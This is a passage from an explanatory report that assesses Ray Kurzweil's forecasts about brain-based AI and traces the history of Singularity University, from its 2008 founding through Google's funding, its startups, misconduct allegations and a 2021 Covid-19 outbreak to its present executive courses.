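- Later in 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

These results are impressive but far from a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The mouse simulation also relied on estimates of how neurons connect, since nobody had mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. It reproduced patterns of electrical activity, but nobody could use it to answer a question or write a program.

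### What produced modern AI

Engineers built the leading AI systems by training large artificial neural networks on data. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of text. They then train the model further by rewarding it for useful answers and correct solutions to problems. None of these steps uses a brain scan or a model of a brain region.

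Brain research did contribute to artificial intelligence, which partly supports Kurzweil's view. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as a simplified account of nerve cells, and the networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 had a layered design that goes back to experiments on the visual cortex of cats. But researchers did those experiments around 1960 by placing electrodes next to single cells, so the design did not come from the yearly doubling of scan resolution and brain data that Kurzweil expected to deliver the software.

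Kurzweil was right that abundant computing would lead to capable AI, but largely wrong about how. Neural networks had existed for decades, and they performed much better once researchers could train larger ones on more data. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition ran on two graphics processors made for video games. His point about a compact design has a loose parallel in these systems, because the program that trains a network is fairly short and nearly all the complexity of the finished system is in the weights it learned.

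His separate forecast that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 does not depend on that route, and he still held to it in 2026. It looks far more plausible than it did in 2009, now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, however, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Computers have already matched human intelligence if that means outdoing experts at some hard problems, but in late 2026, with about three years left, they still could not do everything that a capable person can.

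## Singularity University: the plan and what became of it

Kurzweil ended the talk by announcing a school that he and Diamandis planned to build. He presented it as a consequence of his forecasts, because if technology was about to change so quickly, people had to learn how to use it.

### How it began

Diamandis pitched the idea to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008, according to Singularity University's *Education for exponential times*. On 20 September that year they held a founding conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. According to a slide presentation by Ismail (2011), the school's first executive director, 50 leaders from the San Francisco Bay Area attended.

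The founders had meant to bring together the best teachers and students of fast-growing technologies, but Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted something more ambitious. Kurzweil told the TED audience that Page "made an impassioned speech" urging the school to work on the major problems facing humanity, and that Google would back it if it did. Google then became the school's first "corporate founder". Ismail quotes Page as saying that 99.99999 percent of people are not working on anything that can change the world, which would leave about 700 people who are.

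Kurzweil also said that NASA backed the school, but its support was modest. NASA leased the school space in the research park at Ames, and the announcement originally listed the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the founders (NASA, 2009). NASA later clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and that he and his colleagues had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped run the school or had a financial interest in it. NASA staff could lecture or enrol there, as they could at other educational institutions.

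### The plan

The main programme was a nine-week summer session for graduate students. The founders modelled it on the International Space University, which brings together people from many disciplines to study space. Two of that university's leaders were among the founders.

Kurzweil described core tracks that included artificial intelligence, advanced computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Students would apply these technologies to fields such as energy, ecology, law and entrepreneurship. They would spend the last third of the session on a group project about a major human problem. Kurzweil's example was using the internet to bring health information to poor rural areas. Between summers, the school would run three-day courses for chief executives and ten-day courses for managers.

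The first session began in June 2009, with 40 students and a fee of $25,000. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis wrote that the students came from 13 countries and that their project was to design something that could help a billion people within a decade. He expected 120 students the next year, but Ismail's slides give 80.

The class did not keep growing. According to Singularity University, 693 people had taken part by August 2018, an average of 77 for each of the nine summers. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the technology blogger Socrates argued that Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, and Wikipedia had both achieved more relative to the resources invested in them, and with less hype. Both reach far more people, though neither tries to do what a small residential course does. Diamandis had said in 2009 that the school would complement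 established universities, not compete with them.

### From non-profit to company

The founders set up the school as a non-profit. In 2012 it began converting to a for-profit company, and in 2013 the new company, Singularity Education Group, took over the school's name. It is a benefit corporation, which must pursue a public benefit as well as profit. The change let it sell shares to investors, who put in $32 million in a 2018 funding round.

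By then executive courses had long been a large part of its work. Ismail's slides list one graduate session a year for 80 people, several executive programmes a year for 60 to 80 people each, and shorter courses on medicine, security and the needs of particular companies. In 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, from a non-profit that studied the effects of advanced AI. It later held summits in other countries with partners.

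Despite its name, the school has never been an accredited university. Singularity University's *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?* explains that it awards no degrees and that people who complete the Executive Program receive a certificate. Anyone who wants academic credit has to arrange it with their own university. One partner, the Spanish business school Esade, now runs a four-day course built around a Singularity Summit that gives access to a small qualification, a "microcredential" from Ramon Llull University.

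### Google's grant and the end of the summer programme

In 2015 Google agreed to pay $1.5 million a year for two years so that students could attend the summer programme free. It ended that support in 2017. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in February 2018 and linked Google's decision to the departure of 14 staff.

Rob Nail, the chief executive, disputed this account. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018), he wrote that the school's decision to postpone and redesign the programme had left the 14 people without an assignment, and that the school had made it months before Google acted. He said Google had reduced its funding in response but was still supporting another of the school's startup initiatives. Nail may be right about the order of events, but he said only that Google was open to reconsidering its support once the programme relaunched, and the relaunched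 programme was not free.

It returned as the Global Startup Program, which charged $30,000, offered some scholarships and focused more on existing startups. In November 2019, Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported that Nail was leaving and that the company planned to cut about 60 jobs. Its executive chairman, Erik Anderson, told faculty that the company would look for more individual and corporate members.

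Singularity University's *What is the Global Startup Program?* gives 2019 as the programme's last year but no reason for closing it. Money is the most likely explanation. People starting a company to help the poor can rarely afford $30,000, while an executive's employer often can. The pandemic, which stopped most in-person teaching a few months later, would have made a revival harder.

### The promises about a home and open access

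Kurzweil said the school would have its permanent headquarters at NASA Ames. It stayed for about ten years, then moved to nearby Santa Clara in 2019. Singularity University says it has no formal partnership with NASA.

He also promised that all the intellectual property "created and taught" there would be available online. The company publishes some free material, including the news site Singularity Hub and monthly online discussions. But it sells its courses, and according to Singularity University's *Welcome to Singularity Digital*, buyers can typically watch recordings of its programmes for only a year.

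The school had moved away from this promise by 2011. Ismail's slides from that year carry a notice against copying or distributing them, and one describes the technology of Getaround, a car-sharing company that came out of the school, as "patent-pending". A patent makes the details of an invention public, but others need permission to use the invention. Kurzweil's promise was hard to reconcile with starting companies, because investors usually want a startup to own its technology.

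### The companies

Kurzweil's promise that student projects would continue after the summer held up better. He had imagined students collaborating online, but most of the projects that lasted became companies. Ismail counted 25 startups from the first three summers, about one for every eight students, and the school puts the eventual total at over 100. It also claimed 1,167 "impact innovations" by 2018, most of which cannot have become companies.

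Made In Space set out to manufacture things in orbit. In 2014 it sent the first 3D printer to the International Space Station. The space company Redwire bought Made In Space in 2020.

Matternet set out to serve the billion people who live without roads they can use all year. Its founders planned a network of small electric aircraft that would carry goods between automated ground stations. Much of its business has since been carrying medical samples for hospitals in Switzerland and the United States. In 2022 its drone became the first delivery drone to receive a type certificate, the US regulator's standard approval for an aircraft design.

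Getaround lets people rent out their cars, which it estimates sit idle 92 percent of the time. It won a prominent startup competition in 2011 and joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2022. The exchange later suspended trading in its shares, according to Stock Analysis' *Getaround, Inc. (GETR)*. The company had operated in more than 1,000 cities before February 2025, when it closed its American business because it was short of cash, according to PYMNTS's *Carsharing Marketplaces Getaround and HyreCar Wind Down US Operations*. It said it would continue in Europe.

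This is a respectable record for a programme with fewer than 80 students in a typical year, though none of these companies came close to helping a billion people within a decade. It is also hard to know how much credit the school deserves, because its admissions criteria favoured "proven entrepreneurs", some of whom would probably have started companies anyway.

### Allegations of misconduct

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 investigation also reported allegations of misconduct at the school. As Bloomberg later summarised them, a former student alleged that an astronaut who taught there had assaulted her in 2013, and several executives were accused of theft or fraud. There were also allegations of discrimination.

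Nail replied that many of the accusations concerned the earlier non-profit and people who had since left. He said the company did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. The change from non-profit to company is a weak defence, because Nail had been running the organisation since about 2011. Audits of employment practices are also not evidence against a student's allegation.

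### The Covid-19 outbreak

In January 2021 Diamandis held the Abundance 360 Summit, an indoor conference near Los Angeles. California had banned gatherings because its hospitals were running out of intensive-care beds. Eileen Guo investigated the event for MIT Technology Review, in an article reprinted with notes in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021). At least 84 people attended, by Diamandis's count, and at least 20, including some attendees' relatives, caught Covid-19.

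Singularity University, the summit's parent company, had postponed its own November executive course because of the pandemic. Its head of content, James Del, warned Diamandis by email on 30 November that inviting people to a city under lockdown was "a PR crisis waiting to happen". He copied in the university's chief executive and suggested promoting only the online version. The in-person event still went ahead.

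The organisers required everyone to test negative before travelling and to take another test each day, but did not enforce mask-wearing or ask people to quarantine beforehand. A test can miss an infection for several days after exposure. The first positive result came on 28 January, after most of the guests had flown home.

Diamandis apologised in a blog post, writing that the experience had left him "humbled and pained". He also argued that the event was a broadcast with a studio audience, not a conference. But the organisers had not applied for a filming permit. Local rules also allowed only small, hired audiences, and these guests had paid about $30,000 each for membership. Diamandis admitted that nobody had reported the cases to the health authorities, and suggested this might be because staff, including himself, were ill.

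He then held a webinar promoting unproven treatments to attendees. According to The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products*, he used it to plug one of his own companies.

### What it is in 2026

Singularity University is now an executive education company. It runs courses for individual leaders, designs custom ones for organisations and offers a three-day course on biotechnology. It has more than 15,000 alumni from over 100 countries, by its own count.

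Its main course is the five-day Executive Program, held in October 2026 at a hotel in Mountain View. The table compares the program with the first summer session, using details from Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*.

| | Summer session, 2009 | Executive Program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Graduate students | Senior executives, founders and policymakers |
| Length | Nine weeks | Five days |
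| Fee | $25,000 | $15,900 |
| Fee per day | About $400 | $3,180 |
| Class size | 40 | Up to 120 |
| Location | NASA Ames | A hotel in Mountain View |

Adjusted for inflation, a day now costs more than five times as much as it did in 2009. A full class paying the listed price would bring in $1.9 million in five days, compared with at most $1 million from the first summer's students over nine weeks.

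The subjects have changed less than the student body. The course still opens with a lesson on exponential growth, followed by sessions on AI, biotechnology, robotics and ethics. Participants also do workshops and simulations, but the five-day course is too short for the three-week group project that the founders had used to meet Page's condition.
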